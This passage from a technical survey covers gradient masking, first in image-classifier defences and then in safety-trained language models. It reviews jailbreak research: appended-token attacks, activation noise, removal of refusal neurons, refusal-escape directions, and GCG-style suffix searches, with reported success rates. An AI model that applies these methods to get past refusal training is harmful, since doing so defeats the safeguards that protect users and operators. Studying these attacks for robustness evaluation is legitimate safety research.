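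An attacker can fool a distilled network without using its gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, co-written by Papernot, introduced the term "gradient masking" and describes one such attack. The attacker sends images to the target, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, and computes gradients from the substitute. FGSM failed when it used the gradients of networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, but it succeeded at every temperature when it used a substitute's gradients. Papernot and colleagues hypothesized that distillation flattens the target only near its training images, while the substitute has not been flattened.

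They concluded that defenders should aim to withstand finite changes instead of infinitesimal ones. The 2015 paper had already warned that limiting a network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very near its training examples. It presented distillation as a way around that problem, but the substitute attack suggests that distillation has the same problem.

### Single-step adversarial training

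Adversarial training needs an attack at every training step, so developers have an incentive to use a cheap one. The cheapest is FGSM with a budget of $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at $x'$. This can make the model classify correctly throughout the neighbourhood of $x$, or it can change the gradient at $x$ so that the step does little to raise the loss. The training objective does not rule out the second outcome.

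Tramèr and colleagues found that networks do learn the second solution, and Athalye and colleagues cite that work as an example of a model learning to make its gradients point the wrong way. The gradients are distorted only locally, and Weng and colleagues note that an attacker can escape the distortion by adding a little random noise to the image before computing the gradient.

An invented example shows why so small a change is enough. Suppose that, at a distance $d$ from a training image along some direction, the loss has risen by

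$$L(d) = 1500d^3 + 155d^2 - 0.5d,$$

and the budget is 0.1 either way. The slope at the image is −0.5, so a single-step attack moves to $d = -0.1$, where the loss has risen by only 0.1. On the other side, at $d = 0.1$, it has risen by 3. If the attacker first moves 0.05 in a random direction, half of the time they land at $d = 0.05$, where the slope is +26.25, and the remaining step takes them to the high loss. After ten attempts, the chance of having missed it every time is about one in a thousand.

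A random first step works here because the misleading slope covers a tiny interval, from the image to $d \approx 0.0016$ on the harmful side. A random step would help little against the saturated gate described earlier, because the gate's flat region is much wider.

The classifier in *Practical Black-Box Attacks* that was trained on perturbations of 0.15 had single-step training, which would explain why a substitute's gradients were almost four times as effective against it as the classifier's own. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, researchers have compared masking to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, because a defence may come to rely on masking despite its designers' efforts to prevent this.

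Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden version of the same failure. Partway through training on single-step attacks, a network's accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses, while its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high or even rises. The network has learned to defeat one step taken from the training image, but an attack that recomputes the gradient along the way still works. Developers who track only single-step accuracy will miss the collapse. Common precautions are to start each training attack from a random point and to stop training early. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) mentions a fast training method that uses both.

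Their own experiment produced masking that also made a multi-step attack fail. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on single-step attacks that each began with a large random step, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 0%. They then added label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's target probability from 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes. With that target set to 0.25, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. Most of this effect disappeared when they trained on ten-step attacks instead.

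Softmax saturation is unlikely to be responsible. A ten-class classifier that matched these smoothed labels exactly would give the correct class three times the probability of any other, a logit margin of about 1.1, which is far from saturation. Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothing weakens the gradients during training, so the loss becomes smooth only close to the training images. They claim to prove that the gradient is always smaller with a smoothed label, but this is false for a confident classifier. If the correct class already has a probability of 99%, the gradient at its logit has a size of 0.01 with an ordinary label and 0.74 with the smoothed one. Their experiment is better evidence. They built an attack guided by a second, unmasked network, and it substantially lowered the measured robustness of published defences that use heavy smoothing, even though those defences generally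 passed the usual checks for masking.

### Seven of nine published defences

By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences with multi-step attacks, and many defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network and its weights, but without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions each paper had set.

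They developed a remedy for each of the three forms. For shattered gradients, where some component $g$ has no derivative or a useless one, they run the network normally but replace $g$ with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If $g$ changes its input only slightly, the approximation can simply pass the input through, as in the staircase example:

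$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them. The real component has to stay in the forward calculation, because attacks that also replaced it there were much weaker or failed.

Thermometer encoding is a defence of this type. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy within the 0.031 budget from the reported 50% to 0%.

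The defence's developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. Attack images made on a different network had already lowered accuracy to 67%, suggesting that the 80% figure was too high. BPDA lowered it to 30%, which is worse than the about 50% that adversarial training gives without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

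One defence with stochastic gradients resized each image at random and padded it with zeros at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be no use for the next, so the attacker averages over many choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

The defence's developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. The developers' own strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues' averaged attack reduced it to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier all ten times they tried it.

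Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop of calculations to purify an image before classifying it. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over $z$.

This remedy was the least successful in practice. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, it found images that would have fooled the classifier if the replacement had been exact, but the replacement was imprecise and spoiled them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN was the one defense of the seven that was only partially defeated. BPDA also worked better than expected on PixelDefend, whose developers had thought its loop would be too difficult to differentiate through.

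| Defence | Accuracy reported by its developers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the claimed level for the remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, which trains on multi-step attacks, kept 47% accuracy within the 0.031 budget. These two results help in interpreting the other seven, because they show that the new attacks did not break every classifier. They don't prove that the two defences are robust, which would require ruling out every attack.

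### Ballot classifiers with no defence

All these cases involved networks altered or trained to resist attack, but the ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* had no defence, and their cross-entropy gradients still often rounded to zero. The study compared six kinds of model. Masking affected the three convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small patches of the image, but not the linear classifier or the two vision transformers.

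Masking is easy to recognise when an attacker may change every pixel to any value. Such an attacker can turn a blank bubble into a filled one, so true accuracy under attack must be zero. The 100% accuracy mentioned earlier for the network ResNet-20 was therefore a sign of masking. Under the same kind of attack, another network, VGG-16, had an accuracy of 0% when pixels could change by a quarter of their range and 45.3% when they could change without limit. Allowing larger changes cannot make a network harder to attack, so the attack must have been failing.

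The repair was to change the loss. Croce and Hein had proposed dividing the difference between two logits by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits makes no difference. A ballot classifier has only two classes and therefore no third logit, so the experimenters kept just the top of the fraction:

$$L = -\Big(z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j\Big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is always $(-1, 1)$, with the −1 at the correct class, however confident the network is. An attack on this loss reduced every network's accuracy to zero when the budget was unlimited.

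At small budgets, changing the attack's loss affected the two versions of ResNet-20 differently. One was trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles. Its accuracy was 100% under either loss when each pixel could change by at most 8/255, and the attack with the new loss lowered it only to 99.5% at 16/255. The other was also trained on ambiguous marks, and its accuracy at 4/255 was 16.8% under cross-entropy and zero under the new loss. The first network had masked gradients but also seems to have been robust to small changes, so finding masking does not show that a model is fragile at every budget.

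With an unlimited budget, single-step FGSM on the cross-entropy reduced the first network's accuracy to zero, while three multi-step attacks on the same loss left it at 100%. This is puzzling because, if the gradient was zero at the starting image, FGSM should have had no direction in which to change it. The paper does not explain the difference.

### What carries over to language models

The ballot study shows that ordinary training can produce masking even when no one intends to hide gradients. Safety training could therefore produce it too, although the image experiments can't establish whether it does.

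The output saturation behind the distillation and ballot results should barely affect GCG, as explained earlier. The failures found in single-step training and label smoothing are more relevant, because switching to logits does not fix a gradient that points in the wrong direction. These failures are also a reason to check which attack was used in a language model's adversarial training before trusting its resistance to that attack.

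Several of the remedies depend on continuous inputs. An image attacker can easily start with a random step, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. Thermometer encoding is the closest comparison, since it also gives the network discrete inputs. Its levels are ordered, though, so a ramp between two neighbouring levels approximates the real jump quite well. Tokens have no such order, and converting the result of an embedding-space attack to the nearest tokens may undo the attack.

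Long outputs complicate the choice of loss. For a ballot classifier, the difference between two logits captures the entire decision. A language model can begin by agreeing and then refuse, so repairing the loss at the first token may not be enough. Random sampling of replies doesn't make the gradient random the way random resizing does, because an attacker who scores a fixed target text gets the same loss whichever tokens the model would have sampled.

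Language models also lack an agreed perturbation budget, which is a limit on how much an attack may change the input. A claim such as "47% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031" is precise enough for someone else to test and refute. For prompts, each definition of "small perturbation" would allow different attacks.

Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem either. With an unlimited budget, an image attacker can always succeed by substituting a picture of something else. If an attacker replaces a harmful request to a language model with a harmless one, the model will comply, but nobody would count that as a successful attack. A failed attack on a language model therefore doesn't reveal masking as it did in the ballot classifiers, where the experimenters knew in advance that a successful attack had to exist.

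## What has been measured inside safety-trained language models

To show that a safety-trained language model has masked gradients, a researcher must measure both the input gradient of a stated loss and the change in the output when the input moves by a stated, finite distance, using the same model and prompt. Both measurements are needed because a model with a tiny gradient may be robust, and a large change in the output may be predictable from the gradient.

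Most of the relevant experiments included only one of these measurements, and several changed the model's activations instead of its input. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared finite changes with gradients, but for neurons inside the network.

| Study | Safety-trained models | Change and its size | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 14 open models, 2 closed | One added token | Share of replies without a refusal phrase |
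| Shahani and Scheutz | Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Yi and others | Random noise at every layer, scaled for each model | Share of replies that Llama Guard 2 labels unsafe |
| *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* | Mainly Llama and Qwen | A vector as long as the activation, at one layer | Harmful replies; loss of the original reply |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama-3.1, Gemma-3 | The path from a refused prompt to its jailbreak | Input derivative of an answer-or-refuse signal; first successful point on the path |
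| Liu and colleagues | Mainly Qwen, Llama and Gemma | Swapped letters in keywords; removal of neurons | Difference between refusal and compliance logits |

### One added token

The space that broke Vicuna-7B affected other models very unevenly. Lin and colleagues found that it raised the share of harmful replies from 1% to 92% in the original Llama-7B, from 8% to 62% in ChatGLM-6B and from 0% to 37% in Qwen2-72B. The share rose only from 15% to 21% in MPT-7B and from 0% to 3% in Llama-3-8B, and it stayed at 0% in both sizes of Llama-2 they tried.

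Adding the space also changed which next tokens the affected models considered most likely. The lists with and without the space had little in common, especially in Vicuna and MPT. In Llama-2 and Llama-3, the top 100 tokens were almost the same. MPT's predictions changed about as much as Vicuna's, but its harmful replies rose by only six percentage points, so a large change in the output distribution does not necessarily mean a change from refusal to compliance.

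Llama-2's immunity seems to come from its habit of beginning every reply with a space. When someone adds that space to the prompt, the model moves on to the first word. (The original Llama also begins with a space, but it produces another one after the added space.) To test whether training could teach this habit, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 general instructions, adding a space token at the front of each example for one copy. With a space appended to the prompt, that copy gave harmful replies 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other. Appending other punctuation still drew harmful replies from the more resistant copy, so it had learned to handle the space token but not small changes in general.

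Results from two closed models show the same danger of testing only one token. Claude-3.5-Sonnet gave no harmful replies with or without the space, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of harmful replies was 15% with the space and 19% without it. When Lin and colleagues added a single digit instead, the rates were 28% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These measurements are of finite changes, which are hard to match with a gradient. An input gradient has one vector for each position in the prompt. An appended token occupies a new position, so the gradient at the original prompt contains no estimate of its effect. To get an estimate, an experimenter has to put a placeholder in the new position and compute the gradient there, and the result will depend on the placeholder.

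### Noise in the activations

Shahani and Scheutz avoided this difficulty because their noise leaves the prompt unchanged, but they had to choose how much noise to add. For each model, they ran a single trial at several orders of magnitude, then narrowed the range to noise that visibly changed the model's behaviour but left its text readable. They then repeated the tests 12 times. The reported rise in harmful output of up to 27% therefore comes from noise levels chosen because they changed the model's behaviour, and those levels differ between models.

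In a separate test on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the noise had a standard deviation between 0.004 and 0.009. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a standard deviation of 0.005 gives a noise vector with a length of about 0.32 at every layer and position. The noise's relative size depends on the length of the activation it is added to, and noise from earlier layers accumulates in later ones.

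Shahani and Scheutz conclude that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection. They base this on an experiment with copies of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for different lengths of time on school mathematics problems, not on refusals. The copies scored similarly under heavy noise, but this result may or may not carry over to safety training.

They suggest that Qwen2.5 was an exception because reinforcement learning had built refusal more deeply into its weights. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* casts doubt on this. The researchers tested 100 harmful requests, adding random noise to one layer at a time before each new token. A judge model rated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output harmful on 89% of the requests for at least one choice of layer, and on 45% at the single most vulnerable layer.

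The two results probably differ because noise at every layer can wreck the model's ability to write along with its tendency to refuse. Noise at one layer leaves the rest of the network intact, so the model may stop refusing and still produce fluent text. The 89% figure also overstates how often a single attempt works, because each request got 28 attempts, one for each of the model's layers.

The single-layer noise is also large, although the paper describes the shifts as minor. The experimenters rescaled each noise vector to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation, which gives the two vectors the same length. If the mean is near zero, the noise is almost at right angles to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long. A model that fails under this treatment may still refuse reliably in a wide region around each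 prompt.

The experimenters then fine-tuned models with the same kind of noise for 20 training steps and blended the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The average success rate at and around the most vulnerable layer fell from 29% to 9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These tests again used random noise. A test along the gradient would be more informative, given what happened to image classifiers trained on a single attack that took little compute.

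### Gradients at a hidden layer

The same study did use gradients to attack the original models. The experimenters took a sentence that begins a harmful answer, computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the activation at one layer, and kept only the signs. They scaled the resulting vector to the same length as the random noise. The success rates at the most vulnerable layer allow a comparison between base models and their instruction- and safety-trained versions.

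| Model | Random direction | Gradient direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 41% | 82% |

The gradients had a larger advantage over random noise in the instruct models, at 29 and 41 percentage points, than in the base models. If safety training had destroyed the information in these gradients, that advantage should have disappeared, so the result is good evidence that safety training does not make all gradients useless.

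The result is weaker evidence about the size of the gradients, because a sign-based attack uses only their signs. The gradient is also taken with respect to activations partway through the network, not the input. The input gradient is the product of that gradient and the derivative of all the earlier layers, so a saturated component in those layers could still shrink it toward zero. In the study's set of successful random attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most vulnerable layer was layer 14, halfway through the network, and a gradient taken there would leave the first half unexamined.

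The attack's direction is also unclear. The published formula adds the sign of the gradient to the activation, which would raise the loss on the harmful sentence and make that sentence less likely, whereas an attack meant to elicit it should subtract. When the experimenters repeated the attack with a refusal as the target sentence, success at any layer dropped from 100% to 73% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 99% to 83% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They take this to mean that harmful targets provide a more effective direction.

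The drop may have a simpler explanation. In the two-token case, the gradients of the refusal loss and the affirmative-target loss point in opposite directions, so one of the two targets moves the attack the wrong way whichever sign the code uses. If the code subtracts, despite the formula, the refusal target pushes the model towards refusing. That would explain both the drop and why the refusal target did worse than random noise by the same measure. In that case, the comparison doesn't show which loss has the stronger gradient. Since even the refusal target succeeded on at least 73% of requests, much of the damage must come from the size of the perturbation.

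To map the loss landscape, the experimenters added varying amounts of a gradient-based vector and a random vector to an activation and plotted the loss of the model's original reply. The loss rose much more sharply along the gradient. But the plot, averaged over 20 examples, is for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, so it doesn't show what safety training does to the landscape. It also covers distances up to the full length of the perturbation, and a surface that is steep at that scale could still be flat at the origin.

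One set of results in the paper indirectly concerns the input gradient. The experimenters ran a short version of GCG, with 100 steps and 64 candidates per step, against the base and instruct versions of three models. The share of requests on which the attack succeeded went from 22% with the base version to 20% with the instruct version for Llama-3.2-3B, from 27% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 38% to 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only Llama-3.1-8B shows the kind of drop that masking would produce, and ordinary robustness would produce it too.

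### Finite changes against gradients, neuron by neuron

To find the neurons that control refusal, Liu and colleagues measured refusal with a logit gap, the average logit of a few words that open refusals minus the average for a few that open compliant answers. This gap is a logit margin for groups of tokens, and its sign matched whether the model then refused or complied for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts across three model families.

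The researchers run each prompt twice, the second time with neighbouring letters swapped in the harmful keywords, and record how much each neuron's activation changes. A neuron's score is this change multiplied by how strongly its output weights push the gap up or down. They check the ranking by removing the top-scoring neurons and measuring how far the gap falls.

For comparison, they ranked neurons by the gradient of the gap with respect to each neuron's activation. One version used the gradient at the actual prompt. Another, integrated gradients, averaged the gradient over 20 points along a path, so it also partly measures finite change. The table shows how much the gap fell after they removed the top 50 neurons.

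| Model | Gradient at the prompt | Integrated gradients | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.6% | 29.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.7% | 37.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 63.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.8% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.8% | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 43.4% | 30.2% |

The letter swaps beat the gradient at the prompt in four of the six models, and integrated gradients beat it in four as well. Information from a single point was therefore often inferior to information from a larger change, as one would expect of a curved function. But it was far from worthless, since in every model it found neurons whose removal cut the gap by at least a fifth. (It did much worse when Liu and colleagues removed only ten neurons. In Qwen3.5-2B, removing the ten with the largest gradients widened the gap by 31.6%, because the ranking ignored whether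 a neuron pushed for or against refusal.)

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used the weights and original activations to make a straight-line prediction of how far removing a group of neurons would shift the model's final state towards compliance. For the top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, they predicted a shift of 38.5 units and measured 37.9. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured shift was larger than predicted, by 11% for 50 neurons and by 37% for 1,000. These errors are small compared with the error for the invented gate, where the straight-line estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 100,000.

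However, the Qwen neurons are in the last fifth of the network. The experiment shows that, at least in Qwen3-4B, the final layers turn these neurons' activations into a refusal almost linearly. If a sharp threshold separates refusal from compliance in this model, it must lie between the prompt and those layers, where this test could not detect it.

Liu and colleagues also give the logit gap before and after training for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it was about 4 in the base version and about 16 in the instruct version. If the two groups of words are treated as two tokens, the probability of compliance would fall from 1.8% to about 0.00001%. The saturated softmax alone would shrink the gradient of the refusal loss by the same proportion. This is the most direct sign that safety training flattens the refusal loss, although it comes from a rough conversion, not a measured gradient. The two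 gap values don't show how the slope of the gap with respect to the input changed.

A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a harmful answer either. When Liu and colleagues removed the top 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B and gave it 520 harmful requests, the form of the reply changed in 80% of cases. Most often, a stock refusal became a warning that the act was illegal and unethical. They classed only three replies as compliant, and all three contained disclaimers. In a test of 14 requests that the model had refused before the same removal, they counted 12 replies as compliant afterward, judging from the first 60 tokens. The difference between the two results is too large to be chance, and presumably reflects what each test counted as compliance. Any joint measurement of gradients and output changes would first need to define compliance.

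It would also need to look past the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each of the first four tokens of a refusal that begins "I can't provide". Removing the set for the first token made the model comply with none of 16 requests, while removing the set for the third token, which turns "can" into "can't", made it comply with 14. This resembles the earlier example of a model that is certain to begin with "I" but whose next tokens are easier to change. The result is hard to rely on, however, because removing all four sets together produced compliance only once.

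### Refusal-escape directions

Chen and colleagues come closest to making both measurements. They differentiate with respect to the input embeddings and record where the output changes on the path to a jailbreak. They test five safety-trained models against five attacks, with 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination.

They first measure how far the model leans towards answering. For each pair of a jailbreak and a refused prompt, they take the difference between the two prompts' logits and translate it into a direction $Y$ in the model's final hidden state. The signal is the component of the hidden state along $Y$. It is taken before the softmax, so it does not flatten when the model refuses confidently.

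The derivative of this signal with respect to the embeddings is an input gradient. Some of it may reflect the model's reading of the request, since a model will answer if it stops regarding a request as harmful. Chen and colleagues remove that part and call what remains a refusal-escape direction:

$$R(X) = P_{\mathcal{U}^\perp}\, J(X)^{*}\, Y ,$$

where $J(X)^{*}$ carries the direction $Y$ back through the network to the input, and $P_{\mathcal{U}^\perp}$ removes the component along directions $\mathcal{U}$ that affect perceived harmfulness. A small step along $R$ moves the model towards answering and, to a first approximation, leaves its view of the request unchanged.

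To choose $\mathcal{U}$ for their experiments, Chen and colleagues assume that the whole gradient at the original refused prompt concerns harmfulness. The refusal-escape direction at that prompt is therefore zero by definition, because the whole gradient is subtracted from itself. The gradient there could be of any size, so this zero is not evidence of a vanishing gradient.

Chen and colleagues next insert blanks, which are vectors of zeros, wherever the jailbreak has extra tokens. This step produces the nonzero derivative mentioned earlier. They conclude that added positions expose directions that lead out of refusal. This fits the effect of the appended space fairly well, since a new position lets the input change in ways the original gradient did not cover.

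The blanks may exaggerate the effect, however. Models of this type rescale each position's vector before it enters a layer, typically by

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(x^2) + \varepsilon}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At a blank, the denominator is just $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the rescaling greatly magnifies any small movement. Take $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a token whose embedding has a root-mean-square size of 0.02. One-twentieth of the way from the blank to that token, the rescaled vector is already at 71% of its final length.

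This could partly explain why many jailbreaks succeeded within the first 5% of the path. By then, the first attention layer may already be receiving most of the jailbreak's extra text, even though the distance moved in embedding space is small. An experimenter could check this by repeating the test with ordinary filler tokens instead of the blanks.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the signal's change along the path came from the refusal-escape direction rather than the part they had subtracted. Nearly all of it did, in every model and for every attack. But they subtracted only one direction. A prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 409,600 dimensions, so removing one would matter only if the gradient stayed closely aligned with its original direction. The result therefore suggests that the gradient along the path soon stops resembling the gradient at the start, which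 would hinder an attacker who relies on the starting gradient, however large it is.

The theorem on refusal-escape directions has little bearing on masking because it concerns only models that eliminate these directions completely throughout some region of harmful inputs. The proof assumes that the relevant calculations are real-analytic, which means that their values on any small open region determine their values everywhere in a larger connected one. The attention and feed-forward modules that cancel the directions for harmful inputs must then do the same for benign inputs, where useful answers may require something else. But this rules out only exact zeros. A model could shrink every such direction to a billionth of its former size and still satisfy all the assumptions, and its gradients would look as flat as those of a masked model.

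### Whole tokens and straight lines

An attacker who types text can't take small steps in embedding space. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = \int_0^1 \nabla L\big(E_a + s(E_b - E_a)\big)\cdot(E_b - E_a)\, ds ,$$

and the gradient at the original prompt supplies only the value at $s = 0$. Every point between the two ends is a vector that corresponds to no token, and training never gave the model a reason to behave sensibly there.

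The estimate can go wrong even for a smooth loss with a healthy gradient. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions and length 1, and that the loss depends only on their angle $\theta$, as it might after rescaling. Let

$$L(\theta) = -\cos(\theta - 120^\circ),$$

so that the best possible token lies at 120 degrees, and let the current token lie at 0. The gradient there has a length of 0.87, and the estimated change from switching to a token at angle $\theta$ is $-0.87 \sin\theta$.

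| Angle of the new token | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| 60° | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| 120° | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| 150° | −0.43 | −1.37 |
| 180° | 0 | −1.00 |

The tokens at 30 and 150 degrees have the same estimate, although one is nearly three times as good as the other. The token at 180 degrees appears useless but does as well as the one at 60. The estimates are wrong because the replacements are too far from the point where the attacker computes the gradient. The gradient is correct at that point, and nothing in this example is saturated or hidden.

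This complicates any attempt to infer masked gradients from failed GCG attacks. For example, Lin and colleagues used GCG to search for a single token and found none as effective as the space. The standard GCG code does not allow a lone space as a candidate, so they changed it to permit one. The search still kept switching between tokens over its 100 steps, and the space was not among the five it chose most often. They attribute this to an unstable loss and a narrow objective, but a poor ranking of whole tokens could also produce it.

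The ranking evidence from *ADAPT* did not concern refusals, but testing them directly would take little compute for a one-token suffix. Vicuna has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an experimenter could run the model once for each token, record the exact loss, and compare it with the gradient's estimate. Running the same comparison on the base model would show whether safety training makes the ranking worse. If the ranking is equally bad in both models, the difficulty comes from text being discrete, not from refusal.

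### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above measures the input gradient of a loss and the effect of a finite input change in both a base model and its safety-trained version. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B would be natural choices for such an experiment, since researchers have already compared the two versions of each in other ways. The base version need not refuse outright, because a logit margin or gap is defined for any model. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it already leaned towards refusal.

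For each prompt, the experimenter would compute the gradient of the margin $m$ with respect to the embeddings, then search for the largest fall in the margin within some radius $r$. A useful summary is the ratio between that fall and the fall that the gradient predicts:

$$M(r) = \frac{m(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le r} m(x+\delta)}{r\, \|\nabla_x m(x)\|} .$$

$M(r)$ is exactly 1 for a linear function and about 160,000 for the invented gate at a radius of 0.4. No search can guarantee finding the true minimum, so any measured ratio would be a lower bound, and the search would have to include methods that don't depend on the gradient. Starting from known jailbreaks, as Chen and colleagues did, is one way to find falls that a local search would miss.

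Using the margin keeps the softmax out of the calculation. The experimenter could then also measure the gradients of the refusal loss and the affirmative-target loss, in 32-bit arithmetic, to see how much saturation at the output contributes. Fixing the positions and their number in advance would avoid the problem with blanks.

If only the margin has grown and its slope is about the same in both versions, safety training has flattened the refusal loss, and using a different loss would fix the problem. If $M(r)$ is much higher in the safety-trained version, training has made the starting gradient a worse guide to what lies nearby, which is the more troublesome kind of masking. If the ratio is high in both versions, large language models are hard to attack with gradients for reasons that predate their safety training.

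## Where search without gradients succeeds and gradient attacks fail

Until someone runs that experiment, most of the case for masked gradients in language models rests on comparisons between attacks. If a gradient attack finds no input that makes a model comply, but a gradient-free attack finds one in the same set of allowed inputs, then the gradient attack's failure was not evidence of robustness.

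When a search without gradients succeeds and a gradient attack fails, attributing the failure to gradient masking requires ruling out other explanations. The gradient-free search may have had a larger budget, covered a different set of inputs, or benefited from avoiding the mismatch between gradients, which describe small changes, and the replacement of whole tokens.

### Test cases with a known solution

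In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran the first clean test of this kind on a language model. They began with two gradient-based attacks. ARCA changes one token at a time and uses gradients to shortlist replacements, while GBDA uses gradient descent to adjust a probability distribution over tokens. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a conversation and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase.

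With the extra tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA chat model without safety training, and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA's success rates on the same models were 16%, 10% and 1%. The low rates on Vicuna could mean that it was robust or that the attacks were too weak to reveal its vulnerability.

To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues needed cases where they knew a successful input existed. They took short Wikipedia passages, put every possible sequence of a given length in front of each one (or a million random sequences if there were too many), and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but if the earlier text has opened a square bracket, it may close the bracket instead. They kept passages with only a few possible continuations and made the rarest one the attacker's target. About one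 sequence in a million produced it.

The attacks then had to find any sequence that produced the target. Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of these tests, in which the attacker controlled 2 to 20 tokens. They also tried giving the attacks more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens the attacker controls | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
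| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because it supplied the solutions. The other columns show that a failed attack is only weak evidence that no harmful input exists. Suppose we think a harmful input is as likely to exist as not, and ARCA fails to find one. If ARCA misses 88.9% of the solutions that exist, its failure raises the probability that there is none from 50% to only 53%.

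GPT-2 has no safety training and the targets were harmless, so the attacks must have been weak there for some reason other than masking caused by safety training. That weakness doesn't fully explain the results on Vicuna, though, because the same attack did far better on LLaMA. Safety training may have made the search on Vicuna harder, either by masking gradients or by removing harmful inputs. But the difference between the two models depends on the set-up, since ARCA succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna when the extra tokens came before the question.

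A further experiment suggests that vanishing gradients were not the main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues followed the gradient from the output back to the pixels to attack four models that accept images as well as text. Every attack succeeded within 500 steps. Two of the models were versions of Mini GPT-4, which converts images into vectors and passes them to Vicuna. The gradients had to pass back through Vicuna's layers, and they were still good enough to elicit toxic text. However, the attacker could change the image without limit, and safety training on text may not cover image inputs, so the gradient at an ordinary text prompt could still be less useful.

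### Better gradient attacks

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text attack would succeed, and later in 2023 GCG did. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes several later improvements on GCG. I-GCG changes the target text, the starting suffix and how the attack updates tokens. AmpleGCG trains a model to generate suffixes like those that worked before. DSN also penalises refusals, and SlotGCG looks for better places to insert tokens. The paper's own method runs many short searches and continues the promising ones.

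These changes mostly concern the objective, the starting point and where the tokens are placed. To the extent that they help, something other than a bad gradient caused GCG's earlier failures. An attack that does better on harmful requests may still fail the brute-force test, which Carlini and colleagues regard as the minimum for a reliable attack.

### Random search

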